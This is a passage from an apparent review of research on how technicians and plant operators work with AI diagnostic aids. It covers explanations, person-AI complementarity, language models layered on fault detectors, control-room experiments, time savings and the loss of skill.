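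Combining an explanation with a confidence figure may not help either. Müller's review describes a study in which saliency maps made people agree more with the AI's uncertain predictions and less with its confident ones.

Showing similar past cases is an appealing way to explain a diagnosis in maintenance, because technicians already compare a fault with ones they have repaired. A photograph of an opened bearing from a past case also shows what was wrong with it, independently of the model's diagnosis. But the aid selects which cases to display, and three well-chosen examples can make a wrong diagnosis look convincing.

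Experimental evidence on whether explanations help people catch errors is limited. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites an experiment on predicting people's incomes in which examples improved accuracy when the AI was right. The comparison group had no AI, so the AI's answer alone may have produced the improvement.

### Recent work in plants

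Developers are now using language models to explain in sentences how much each sensor reading contributed to a recommendation. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a high-pressure grinding roll, which crushes material between two rollers. The software calculates how much each of 22 inputs influenced a recommended setting, then a language model writes an explanation for the operator. A mathematical shortcut makes the calculation more than 40 times faster, which is fast enough for live use, and gives almost identical results.

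Experts gave feedback on the explanations, but that didn't test whether operators would catch a bad recommendation. Fluent text is easier to read than a list of weights, but not necessarily easier to verify. In the maze experiments, a route described in words took more effort to check than the same route drawn on the maze.

EXPLAIN, a European project that ran from 2022 to 2025, involved process operators from the start and covered eight industrial uses, including vibration monitoring and operator support. Its partners evaluated prototypes through interviews, surveys and tests in real plants, according to *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries* by ITEA, the research programme behind the project. ITEA lists commercial and internal uses of the results but gives no figures on how many errors operators caught.

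Software can also do some of the checking before a technician sees the advice. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes a deployed maintenance assistant that links its advice to specific evidence and uses fixed rules to suppress conclusions that lack enough support.

*XAgentMaint*, presented in April 2026, reports one of the few recent measurements of performance in maintenance tasks. Its developers tested 22 participants, and those who received explanations finished diagnostic tasks 28% faster than those who received only a numerical score. They might have been faster because the explanations helped them find the fault, or because they found the explanations convincing and stopped looking. To tell which, the developers would have to include wrong diagnoses with equally fluent explanations and count how many participants accepted those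 diagnoses.

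## Complementarity: when person and model together beat either alone

At the Siemens factory, workers with heatmaps did slightly better than the AI would have done alone. Companies usually hope for this when they pair a person with a diagnostic aid, but in most of the research the pair does worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

### The selector oracle

A person and a model are complementary when they are right on different cases, so that together they could beat either alone. Whether they actually do so is a separate question. (Some researchers only speak of complementarity when they do. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), for example, treats it as a yes-or-no property of the team's results.)

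Researchers measure the potential for complementarity with a selector oracle, an imaginary judge who picks the right answer whenever the person or the model has it. In this invented example, a technician and an AI aid diagnose ten faults separately, and the technician then sees the aid's diagnosis of each fault and makes the final decision.

| Fault | Technician alone | Aid alone | Technician's final diagnosis | Selector oracle |
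|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 6 and 7 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| 8 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 9 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Total right | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 |

With the aid, the technician got seven faults right instead of six, but the plant would have done better using the aid's diagnoses alone. The technician rejected the aid's correct diagnosis on fault 8 (a missed correction) and dropped their own correct diagnosis for the aid's wrong one on fault 9 (a harmful acceptance). Without these two mistakes, the pair would have got nine faults right, matching the oracle.

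If nobody changes an answer on which both agree, then

pair's score = aid's score + aid's errors that the person fixes − missed corrections

The technician could fix only one of the aid's errors, fault 9, so to beat the aid they would have had to fix that error and accept all three of the aid's corrections. The more accurate the aid is than the person, the harder it is for the pair to beat the aid.

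A high oracle score, the share of cases in which at least one of the pair is right, doesn't prove that the pair could do much better than either member alone. If two people guess coin tosses independently, at least one is right 75% of the time, but no way of choosing between their guesses is right more than 50% of the time. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that a pair can beat its better member only if the two don't make too many of the same mistakes and their confidence helps show which one is right. Their analysis covers methods that combine two existing answers, but a technician who argues with a colleague or a chatbot may also arrive at a third diagnosis, which the oracle score doesn't count.

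### What the experiments find on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. The paper expresses each difference in standard deviations so that results from very different tasks can be averaged.

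| Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, as a technician does when selecting a fault. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks comes from only 34 comparisons, so it could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

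Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. When people were better, the pair did better than either alone, beating people by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by an average of 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right in 55% of cases, the AI in 73% and the pair in 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right in 81% of cases, the AI in 73% and the pair in 90%.

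The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The arithmetic of the ten faults probably contributes too. Cases that only the AI got right outnumbered cases that only the person got right by 18 per 100 with the hotel reviews, whereas with the birds the person was ahead by 8 per 100.

Results varied very widely between experiments, so these averages can't predict the result for a particular plant. The selection also left out work that neither the person nor the model can finish alone. A diagnostic aid can't open a pump, so maintenance sometimes can't be left to the aid alone. But the aid could choose alone which diagnosis to act on, and on that question the truck technicians fit the general pattern. The tool improved their risk estimates, but they still did worse than the researchers' own model.

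A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found a similar pattern for generative AI, such as language models. AI agents searched the literature, selected 420 papers and extracted 1,955 comparisons. Person-AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, pairs did worse than the better of person or AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, or by 0.20 without outlying experiments. Pairs did relatively well when person and AI handled different parts of a task, but the researchers tested many such patterns without correcting for the number of tests. They checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the automated process, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

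### The effect of feedback and dialogue

The main challenge to the pessimistic average concerns experimental design. For *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical experiment, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

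When people received both explanations and feedback, person and model together beat the better of the two alone by about 0.3 standard deviations, although the margin of error includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better one alone by 0.31. Feedback may explain the difference, because people can't learn when an aid is wrong if nobody tells them. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the cause could be something else that differed between them.

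If Berger and colleagues are right, the laboratory average is too pessimistic for technicians who open the machine, but may be about right for control-room operators, who get much less feedback. A plant could give both groups more feedback by sending them the workshop's findings on each case they diagnosed.

Dialogue may also help. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data on 667 people who answered mathematics, physics and moral questions, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. They improved by an estimated 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 16 with a much weaker model that scored only 39% alone. They also improved on questions the AI couldn't answer by itself, so they weren't just copying.

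The researchers then applied the same analysis to 1,621 people who had received AI advice with explanations but couldn't reply to it. These people achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain that a perfect choice between the two answers would have brought. On every question that the AI got wrong, they did worse than people without AI. Most diagnostic suggestions are one-way advice of this kind. However, the two datasets differ in tasks and participants as well as in whether people could reply to the AI, and neither involved industrial staff, so it is too early to conclude that a chat window fixes the problem.

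### Language models on top of diagnostic tools

Developers are now building systems that pair a specialist fault detector with a language model. The detector, trained on data from one kind of equipment, analyses the sensor readings and identifies a likely fault. The language model then uses this diagnosis, together with manuals, repair history and technicians' notes, to write advice for the technician.

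For the cooling-water pump, the detector might report damage to the bearing's outer ring. The language model could find a note that somebody moved the accelerometer last week, and advise the technician to check its mounting before ordering a new bearing. The detector can't read the note, so the two could be complementary. But the language model can also lead the technician to reject a correct diagnosis.

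*Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* describes Condition Insight, IBM's maintenance assistant. Conventional software first condenses work orders and meter readings into a summary. A table of known failure modes limits which explanations the language model can give, and fixed rules check its overall assessment of each machine. IBM's researchers tried the system on about 1,500 machines at 14 sites and report that practitioners overrode it mainly because of local knowledge or a planned change in operations.

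The study measured how often the data supported the system's statements and how often its verdict matched the fixed rules. More restrictive instructions to the language model raised agreement with the rules from about 70% to about 90%. Neither measure shows whether the machines had the faults, or whether the advice was better than what the rules or an engineer would have produced alone.

It isn't obvious whether the person or the model is stronger. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models choose an action after an alert. They turned 118 expert-written monitoring rules for equipment such as chillers and boilers into 6,690 multiple-choice questions about what to inspect or repair. The best model scored 73.6%, while nine practitioners averaged 45.0% on a small sample of questions.

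This suggests that the language model could sometimes outperform the person it is paired with. But when the researchers reversed the conditions in a question, so that the original answer became wrong, the leading model still chose that answer 63% of the time. It had apparently learned which action usually goes with which alert and did not properly evaluate the readings. The practitioners also had to answer without a machine to inspect.

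### Kim's test on a simulated chemical plant

*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) reports the most direct test of a language model on top of a detector. The test used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have long used to compare fault diagnosis methods. It covered 150 simulation runs, 25 normal and 25 with each of five faults. The detector was a logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical model, which Kim had trained on 300 other runs.

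Seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each diagnosed every run three times. The first time, they received a numerical summary of the plant's 52 variables and a description of the possible faults. The second time, they received the same text, which showed how much their answers varied by chance. The third time, the text also contained the specialist's diagnosis.

| Source of the diagnosis | Right |
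|---|---|
| Language model alone | 64.67% |
| Language model with the specialist's diagnosis | 77.43% |
| Specialist alone | 83.33% |
| Selector oracle | 92.76% |

Adding the specialist's diagnosis improved the language models' accuracy by 12.8 percentage points, but the combination was still 5.9 points less accurate than the specialist alone (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 12.0). Comparing only the first two rows would show the improvement but not the shortfall.

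Kim's counts show where the combination lost ground. With seven models and 150 runs, there were 1,050 cases.

| Right before combining | Cases | Final diagnosis right | Final diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 580 | 571 | 9 |
| Only the specialist | 295 | 155 | 140 |
| Only the language model | 99 | 84 | 15 |
| Neither | 76 | 3 | 73 |

The language models missed 140 of 295 chances to correct a wrong answer by accepting the specialist's (47%), but they replaced a right answer with the specialist's wrong one in only 15 of 99 possible cases (15%). They ended up right on 87 cases that the specialist got wrong, and wrong on 149 that it got right. To match the specialist, they could have missed at most 78 corrections (26%). Under-reliance therefore caused far more errors here than over-reliance, so a safeguard against copying wrong diagnoses would have addressed the smaller problem.

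The average includes models that behaved in opposite ways. On its own, Claude Opus 5.5 was as accurate as the specialist, and its final answers included none of the 15 corrections available to it. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 56 of 58 corrections but also gave up 9 of the 12 right answers it should have kept. It was the only model to beat the specialist, by one run out of 150.

Kim then tried to fix the problem with new instructions. Telling the models to weigh both sources and not to defer automatically to either reduced harmful acceptances from 15 to 6, but increased missed corrections from 140 to 161. Also reminding them of their own earlier diagnosis eliminated harmful acceptances, but raised missed corrections to 215 and lowered accuracy to 72.2%. The radiologists who recorded their own findings first were similarly reluctant to revise them. Having four of the models reason for longer made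 them more accurate on their own, but didn't clearly close the gap to the better source.

### How far the result carries

The study shows that the advice reaching a technician can be worse than the detector's own diagnosis. No technicians took part, so it does not show what they would do with that advice. The language models also had no maintenance notes or manuals for the particular case, although using such documents is the main reason for adding a language model.

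The wording may have contributed to the missed corrections. The models were told only that an "external diagnostic advisor" suggested a certain fault, and that this was not itself physical evidence. They were not given the specialist's accuracy or its confidence in each case. A technician would also find it hard to decide how much weight to give a suggestion without that information.

Kim chose the specialist to leave room for disagreement. Candidates had to make at least 15 errors on a separate set of 150 runs, and at least one language model had to be as accurate as the candidate. Two candidates qualified, and Kim's rule was to choose the one that failed on more runs that a language model got right. This selection partly explains the large gap between the specialist and the oracle. The deficit was almost the same with the other candidate, at 5.7 points.

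Results from real bearings on test rigs were less clear. The combination was reliably worse than the better source in three of the 22 comparisons with enough errors to analyse, and reliably better in one. The other 18 were inconclusive.

The results also depend on the mix of normal and faulty runs, and the published counts are detailed enough to calculate them separately for each. The specialist reported a fault in 14 of the 25 normal runs, a false alarm rate of 56%, which is too high for a control room.

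| | Normal runs right | Faulty runs right |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 95.4% | 58.5% |
| Language model with the specialist's diagnosis | 90.3% | 74.9% |
| Specialist alone | 44.0% | 91.2% |

Only one run in six was normal, which favoured the specialist. If p is the share of normal runs, the combination and the specialist are equally accurate when

0.903 × p + 0.749 × (1 − p) = 0.440 × p + 0.912 × (1 − p), so p ≈ 0.26

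If between about 26% and 76% of the runs had been normal, the combination would have beaten both the specialist and the language models alone. Above 76%, the language models alone would have been the most accurate, mainly because they seldom reported a fault. These percentages are rough because the test included only 25 normal runs, and an engineer could reduce the specialist's false alarms by raising its threshold. But a plant can't apply the ranking from Kim's test without considering how often its own equipment is faulty.

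Designers may be able to make language models less easily misled by giving them more specific evidence. Kim deliberately gave the models wrong advice on a set of bearing recordings. When the models had only a general summary of the vibration, the advice overturned 34% of their initially correct diagnoses, after allowing for chance variation. When they also had the knock frequencies expected for each kind of damage and the peaks measured at those frequencies, the figure fell to about 10%. On another set of recordings, similar evidence cut the share of damaged bearings that the models called healthy from 48% to under 1%, but the false alarm rate rose from 26% to 88%.

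### Comparing a combined system with its best part

Before a plant adopts a combined system, it should compare the system with its best single part on the same cases. If the system adds a language model to a detector, the parts are the detector, the language model and the technician working unaided. It isn't enough to show that technicians do better with the system than without it, because the detector alone might have helped them more.

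The plant can run much of this test on old cases in which someone opened the machine and recorded the fault. The test needs the detector's diagnosis, the language model's diagnosis without the detector, and the combined advice. The language model's input must exclude notes written after the repair. If the pattern resembled Kim's, about 500 cases would be enough to detect a gap of 5.9 points. Old repairs include few healthy machines and few faults that everyone missed, so the plant should add ordinary periods without a fault and weight the results by how common each kind of case is.

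An evaluation should count missed faults and false alarms separately, since one may do far more harm than the other. Measuring the technician's contribution requires a new trial in which some technicians see the detector's diagnosis, some see the combined advice and others see neither.

If the detector performs better, the plant can still use the language model. It could have the language model collect the relevant notes and manual pages and leave the diagnosis to the detector, the kind of division of labour that did relatively well in *AutoAnalysis*. It could also combine the two diagnoses with a fixed formula fitted to past cases. Kim didn't test such formulas, but Berger and colleagues point out that statistical combinations of independent human and AI judgements often beat both.

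Whichever design it chooses, the plant can show the technician the detector's original diagnosis next to the language model's advice. In Kim's test, exactly one of the two was right in 394 of the 1,050 cases. A technician who sees only the final advice would not know that the two disagreed, and would have no particular reason to take the measurement that could settle it.

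## Speed, workload and skill: what suggestions change at work

A more accurate diagnosis doesn't necessarily get a machine running sooner or make a technician's job easier. When vendors and researchers report that an aid saves time or improves performance, they may mean that people identify a fault sooner, finish the correct repair sooner, or find the work less demanding. They rarely report whether people keep enough skill to manage when the aid fails. An aid can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another.

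### Time to a diagnosis and time to a correct repair

Suppose a technician takes 40 minutes to diagnose the cooling-water pump and an hour to repair it. One diagnosis in ten is wrong, and each wrong one costs another two hours, because the technician does an unnecessary repair and has to start again. (All these numbers are invented.) The average time to a correct repair is

diagnosis + repair + share wrong × extra time = 40 + 60 + 0.10 × 120 = 112 minutes

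An aid cuts the diagnosis to 10 minutes, but technicians who use it get 30% of their diagnoses wrong. The average time to get the pump back becomes 10 + 60 + 0.30 × 120 = 106 minutes. The vendor can truthfully advertise a 75% faster diagnosis, but the plant gets its pump back only 5% sooner. If more than 35% of the diagnoses were wrong, the average time would be longer with the aid than without it.

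Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental and physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. A lower score may mean that the aid has taken over tedious steps, or that people have stopped checking its diagnoses. Skill is even harder to measure, because researchers have to take the aid away to see how well people manage without it.

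### A mock machine-tool circuit

In *Evaluating Technicians’ Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance* (2024), researchers at Pennsylvania State University measured how long people took to repair a model circuit. The researchers based it on a circuit that often fails in computer-controlled machine tools, in which a sensor detects whether a door is closed. The model had nine parts: the sensor, a battery, a switch, a light bulb and five cables. Four were faulty, and participants had to find them with a multimeter and replace them.

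Fifteen participants used a fault tree, which led them through the possible causes in a fixed order. Another 15 used an "AI" screen that listed each part and the probability that it was faulty. The researchers later recruited 15 more people, who worked without an aid.

| | No aid | Fault tree | "AI" ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 390 s | 477 s | 563 s |
| Average number of parts tested | 6.6 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
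| Good parts replaced by the whole group | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Average workload score | 7.1 | 6.4 | 8.6 |

The researchers had expected the AI group to be faster than the fault-tree group, but it was 86 seconds slower. The unaided group was the fastest. In the comparison of all three groups, only the time difference between the AI group and the unaided group was statistically significant.

The experiment doesn't show that AI diagnosis slows technicians down, because no AI was involved. The experimenters assigned the probabilities themselves. They did so at random, except that anyone who followed the ranking would find the last faulty part on the eighth test. The fault tree also took eight tests. Someone who tests nine parts in random order, four of them faulty, needs on average

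4 × (9 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 8 tests

to find all the faulty ones. The two aids therefore led people to the faults no faster than chance would have. A good ranking would put the four faulty parts first and spare the technician four tests. Testing a cable took about 45 seconds, so this would save roughly three minutes, enough to make the AI group about as fast as the unaided one.

The Penn State researchers blame the interface for the AI group's slowness. They broke the task down into small steps and estimated that the AI screen added 2.65 seconds to each test, or about 21 seconds overall. This explains only about a quarter of the 86-second gap. The remaining 65 seconds were no longer statistically significant, but with 15 people per group, that is weak evidence that they were due to chance. The researchers also estimate that showing two parts at a time instead of all nine would save 8.4 seconds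 and reduce memory load by 15%, but they haven't tested this version with participants.

In the experiment, the people without a diagnostic aid did the fewest tests, although the researchers conclude that an aid may improve productivity by reducing that number. The unaided people may have reasoned from the circuit's wiring, while most of the others tested parts in the order the aid gave them. The researchers recruited the unaided group separately, so it might also have been more able, but in a warm-up exercise its members tested single parts no faster than the others.

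The unaided group was faster but replaced nine good parts, while the fault-tree group replaced three. The difference, 0.4 parts per person, could be due to chance. If it is real, using the fault tree took about three and a half extra minutes for each good part it saved. That time is worth spending to save a $200 part if the machine would be idle anyway. On a production line where each minute of downtime costs $500, the extra time would cost about $1,800.

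Workload did not differ significantly between the groups, but the comparison was too small to rule out an effect. The 95% confidence interval implied by the published figures runs from a workload score 0.7 points lower with the AI ranking than with the fault tree to one 4.9 points higher. All 30 people in the two original groups were students with no experience of such repairs. A working technician would know which parts usually fail, and might gain less from a good ranking or be quicker to ignore a poor one.

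### Four versions of a control room

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) provides much more detailed evidence, this time for control rooms. The experiment used a simulated formaldehyde plant and 92 participants, most of them master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy. The participants were in four groups, each with a different set of tools.

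| Group | Alarms | Written procedures | AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the same colour | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

The AI compared the plant's readings with a model of how the plant should behave. When the two conflicted, it looked for a fault that could explain the conflict and recommended what to do. A second program, trained by trial and error, supplied exact settings, such as the flow of nitrogen into a tank.

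After up to 45 minutes of training, all participants faced the same three problems in the same order. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and participants had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and participants had to switch to a slow-starting backup and turn down a pump until the backup was running. In the third, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. Only a field crew could repair the fault, so participants had to prevent a shutdown for 18 minutes.

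### Faster first actions, similar outcomes

People with the AI acted much sooner. In the first problem they took manual control of the nitrogen valve after an average of 107 seconds, compared with 276 seconds for people without it. They made their last adjustment to the valve after 259 seconds rather than 339, a smaller difference that could be due to chance. In the second problem they switched to the backup supply after 155 seconds rather than 361. In the third they also acted earlier, but the difference was not significant.

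The written procedures help explain the time saved. They begin with troubleshooting, continue with control actions and end with a check of the result. The AI did the troubleshooting and displayed a shorter list of actions. Participants who followed the list could skip their own diagnosis, which made them faster but gave them less reason to work out what had happened.

The papers also report better "overall performance" with the AI, but this largely reflects speed. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) explain that they graded performance by how quickly people cleared the alarm. The fastest quarter counted as "optimal", the next quarter as "good" and everyone else as "poor", so half of the participants had to be "poor" even if all of them kept the plant safe.

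In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) separately recorded what happened to the plant, from a safe state through air in the tank to a shutdown, an imploded tank or an overheated reactor. These outcomes were nearly the same with and without the AI, though the scenarios may have been too easy or the groups too small to reveal a difference. The experiment still gives good evidence that the AI made people act faster, but little that it made the plant safer.

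Another aid did reduce mistakes. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which 32 graduate students had to identify abnormal operating procedures for a nuclear power plant. With the aid, they made 25% fewer errors and took 25% less time to decide.

### Trouble in the alarm flood

The AI helped least in the third problem, an alarm flood, when operators would seem to need help most. Abbas and colleagues report that the AI group's control settings became less accurate and that its members found the work more demanding. The group also had trouble matching the recommended settings precisely, because the reactor kept changing during each adjustment.

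The accuracy figure may be misleading because the researchers compared people's settings with a fixed value from the written procedure, while the AI adapted its recommendations to the state of the plant. Someone who followed a sensible recommendation could score as inaccurate. The finding of higher workload doesn't have this problem, and it fits what the experimenters saw.

In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (2024), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues report that several participants didn't notice the AI's suggestion at first. Some skipped crucial steps while using it and failed to solve the problem. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and a few turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to read them. People who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted, became confused and gave up on the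 AI.

During the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, and none of them managed to. A recommendation on the same crowded screen is unlikely to get operators to ignore the other alarms either. Abbas and colleagues suggest either fully automating the response in such situations or leaving it to the operator. A plant could also suppress the less important alarms first, which would make any advice easier to follow.

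Participants' ratings support improving the alarms first. Amazu and colleagues asked participants to rate, on a five-point scale, how well the display helped them tell which alarms mattered. Among groups using paper procedures in the alarm flood, the average was 2.2 when all alarms were the same colour and 4.1 when colours showed their priority. Adding the AI did not raise the rating. The AI group also rated the written procedures no higher than the group with the same procedures but no AI. In the second problem, the AI group rated them lower than the group with paper procedures and coloured alarms rated theirs (4.0 against 4.6). The ratings measure how helpful people found these features, not their effect on performance, but colouring alarms costs far less than building a model of the plant.

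### Did operators understand less?

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening, why, and what will happen next. An operator with little of it can follow a correct recommendation but won't know what to do if the recommendation stops making sense. In their abstract and conclusion, Abbas and colleagues report that situation awareness increased with the AI, but in their results section they report that it decreased.

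The decrease comes mainly from questions that the experimenters asked aloud during each problem, rating the answers from 1 to 5. A questionnaire that participants filled in afterwards showed no significant difference. The spoken questions seem the better test, since people may not know what they have failed to notice, but the two groups got different questions. The experimenters asked people without the AI which alarm to check first and why an alarm had gone off. They instead asked the AI group what the AI's suggestion was about and whether it was clear what to do and why.

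The timing also differed. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues note in *Experiment data* (2024) that most participants answered at about the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes, while the AI group answered right after particular actions. A lower score could therefore come from a different question or a less convenient moment. The experiment doesn't establish that the AI reduced people's understanding, nor does it support the claim that the AI increased it.

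Eye tracking gives a more direct hint. During the critical alarm in the second problem, people with the AI looked mostly at its suggestion and the controls, and less at the written procedure, which fits with their skipping the troubleshooting steps. But people can look at information without understanding it, as the AutoCAMS students did with their readings, so gaze alone isn't conclusive.

### Workload and the body

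On the workload questionnaire, the groups with and without AI differed significantly only in frustration, which was lower with the AI. Physical measurements might detect strain that people don't report. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 41 participants, 21 of whom had used the AI. They adjusted most measurements for each person's readings from before the problems began.

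| Measurement | With AI | Without AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil diameter | 3.3 mm | 3.5 to 3.6 mm | Yes (p = 0.003) |
| Pulse, beats per minute | 72 to 74 | 80 to 83 | No (p = 0.15) |
| Skin temperature | 32.1 to 32.6 °C | 31.3 to 31.9 °C | No (p = 0.63) |
| Skin conductance, relative to breaks | 0.9 to 1.4 | 1.1 to 1.4 | No |

Mietkiewicz and colleagues are too confident in interpreting the AI group's smaller pupils as strong evidence of a lower mental load. Pupils widen when people concentrate hard, but they also shrink in brighter light, and the AI group spent more time looking at a part of the screen that the other group didn't have. The analysis also counts each person's three scenarios as separate observations. Measurements from the same person tend to be similar, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the p-value suggests.

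A lower mental load could be good or bad. People need to concentrate less when they carry out a recommendation than when they diagnose a fault themselves. Smaller pupils, which suggest a lower load, could mean that the AI freed people for other work or that it led them to stop thinking about the plant.

Few of the experiment's participants had ever worked in a control room, and none had more than 45 minutes of training on the plant, which had 80 alarms. An experienced operator may already know the first action to take, which would shrink the AI's main advantage. Everyone did the hardest problem last, so the effects of the alarm flood are hard to separate from those of tiredness. The researchers also assumed the AI's recommended settings were the best possible, so the time savings apply to good advice.

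### Time savings reported from workplaces

Working technicians and operators have far more experience than these students, but studies of them at work are usually less rigorous. Surveys are the easiest evidence to collect. In 2025 the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming reported on a US survey that asked users of generative AI how many extra hours they would have needed without it. Their estimates came to 5.4% of working time, or about two hours in a 40-hour week.

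That average covers users in all occupations, many of whom work at a desk. A maintenance technician who reports two hours saved may have spent less time writing up work orders, which is a real benefit but doesn't mean any machine was running again sooner. People also have to guess how long a job would have taken without AI. And a technician who quickly replaced the wrong part would count the time as saved, particularly if a colleague on the next shift had to fix the mistake.

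Companies can measure repair times directly, but they tend to publish a single percentage. Siemens said in 2025 that pilot projects with its AI maintenance assistant had cut the time spent on reactive maintenance (repairs after a breakdown) by an average of 25%. To interpret this figure, a plant manager would need to compare it with the change at similar sites without the assistant over the same period. A site that adopts a new aid often tidies up its records, trains its staff and stocks more spare parts at the same time, and any of these could shorten repairs. The manager would also need to know how many machines failed again soon after repair.

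Companies rarely publish figures on wrong repairs, perhaps partly because wrong repairs are hard to measure. Suppose a company randomly gives some crews an aid, and repair times vary with a standard deviation of 60% of the average. Detecting a 10% cut in repair time then takes about 560 jobs with the aid and 560 without it. Detecting a rise in repeat repairs from 10% to 13% takes about 1,800 of each. A pilot with 600 jobs per group could therefore show that the aid saves time but be too small to detect that it also increases repeat repairs by nearly a third.

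The better studies of industrial staff each cover part of the problem. The circuit-board experiment at Siemens had a randomly chosen comparison group and counted wrong decisions, but the workers judged photographs and made no repairs. The truck-fleet study followed real repairs and breakdowns but had no comparison fleet. A randomised trial that follows technicians from the first suggestion to a lasting repair would fill the gap, but nobody seems to have published one.

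### Skill when the aid is gone

The fear that automation erodes skill is older than AI diagnosis. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that operators who only monitor an automatic process lose the ability to control it, yet they have to take over when something unusual happens. She also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they gained by running it manually. Later operators don't get that practice, so a plant could run well for years and then have trouble as experienced staff retire.

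Her reasoning applies readily to diagnosis. A technician who has read vibration spectra for 20 years may still recognise bearing damage after a long period with an aid, while an apprentice who has always had the aid may never learn to. But for technicians and control-room operators, this is still mostly a fear. To measure the loss, researchers would have to test the same staff without the aid before they start using it and again months or years later. None of the industrial studies described here did that. The AutoCAMS students still diagnosed faults well when they returned to manual work, but they had used their aid for only two hours.

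Some longer-term evidence comes from other professions. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If plant staff are similar, technicians would get worse at working out whether a bearing needs changing long before they lost the ability to change it.

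Doctors may lose diagnostic skill within months of starting to use AI. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When working without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of examinations before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. The doctors' task was also visual search, which is closer to inspecting circuit boards than to diagnosing a pump.

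Workers can also learn from suggestions. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gave them AI-written suggestions. The agents solved more problems per hour, and those who had been using the software still did better during outages than before they had it, apparently because they had learned from the suggestions. They saw complete answers that they could reuse, and could quickly tell from customers' reactions whether an answer worked. A technician might improve in the same way by seeing the relevant peak in the spectrum and then opening the bearing, but would learn much less from reading only "replace bearing".

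Abbas and colleagues propose using their control-room AI to train new operators, arguing that trainees could concentrate on the necessary steps and later generalise from them. Their experiment can't show whether this works, because the AI group never had to solve a problem without the AI. A trainer could test this by giving trainees one more fault with the recommendations switched off. If those who had learned with the AI took longer or chose worse actions than those who had used the written procedures, the AI would have sped up the exercise but taught them less.

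A plant can both preserve and measure skill by having technicians diagnose some faults unaided. If a technician handles 200 faults a year and diagnoses one in ten without the aid, taking 30 minutes longer on each, this adds ten hours of work a year. Thirty technicians would produce 600 unaided cases a year, roughly enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 73% between one year and the next if the faults are about equally difficult. The plant should choose the cases at random from faults where a delay is safe. If technicians chose them, they would probably pick the easy ones, and their skill would appear unchanged even as they lost the ability to diagnose difficult faults.

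## Expert feedback: correcting the model

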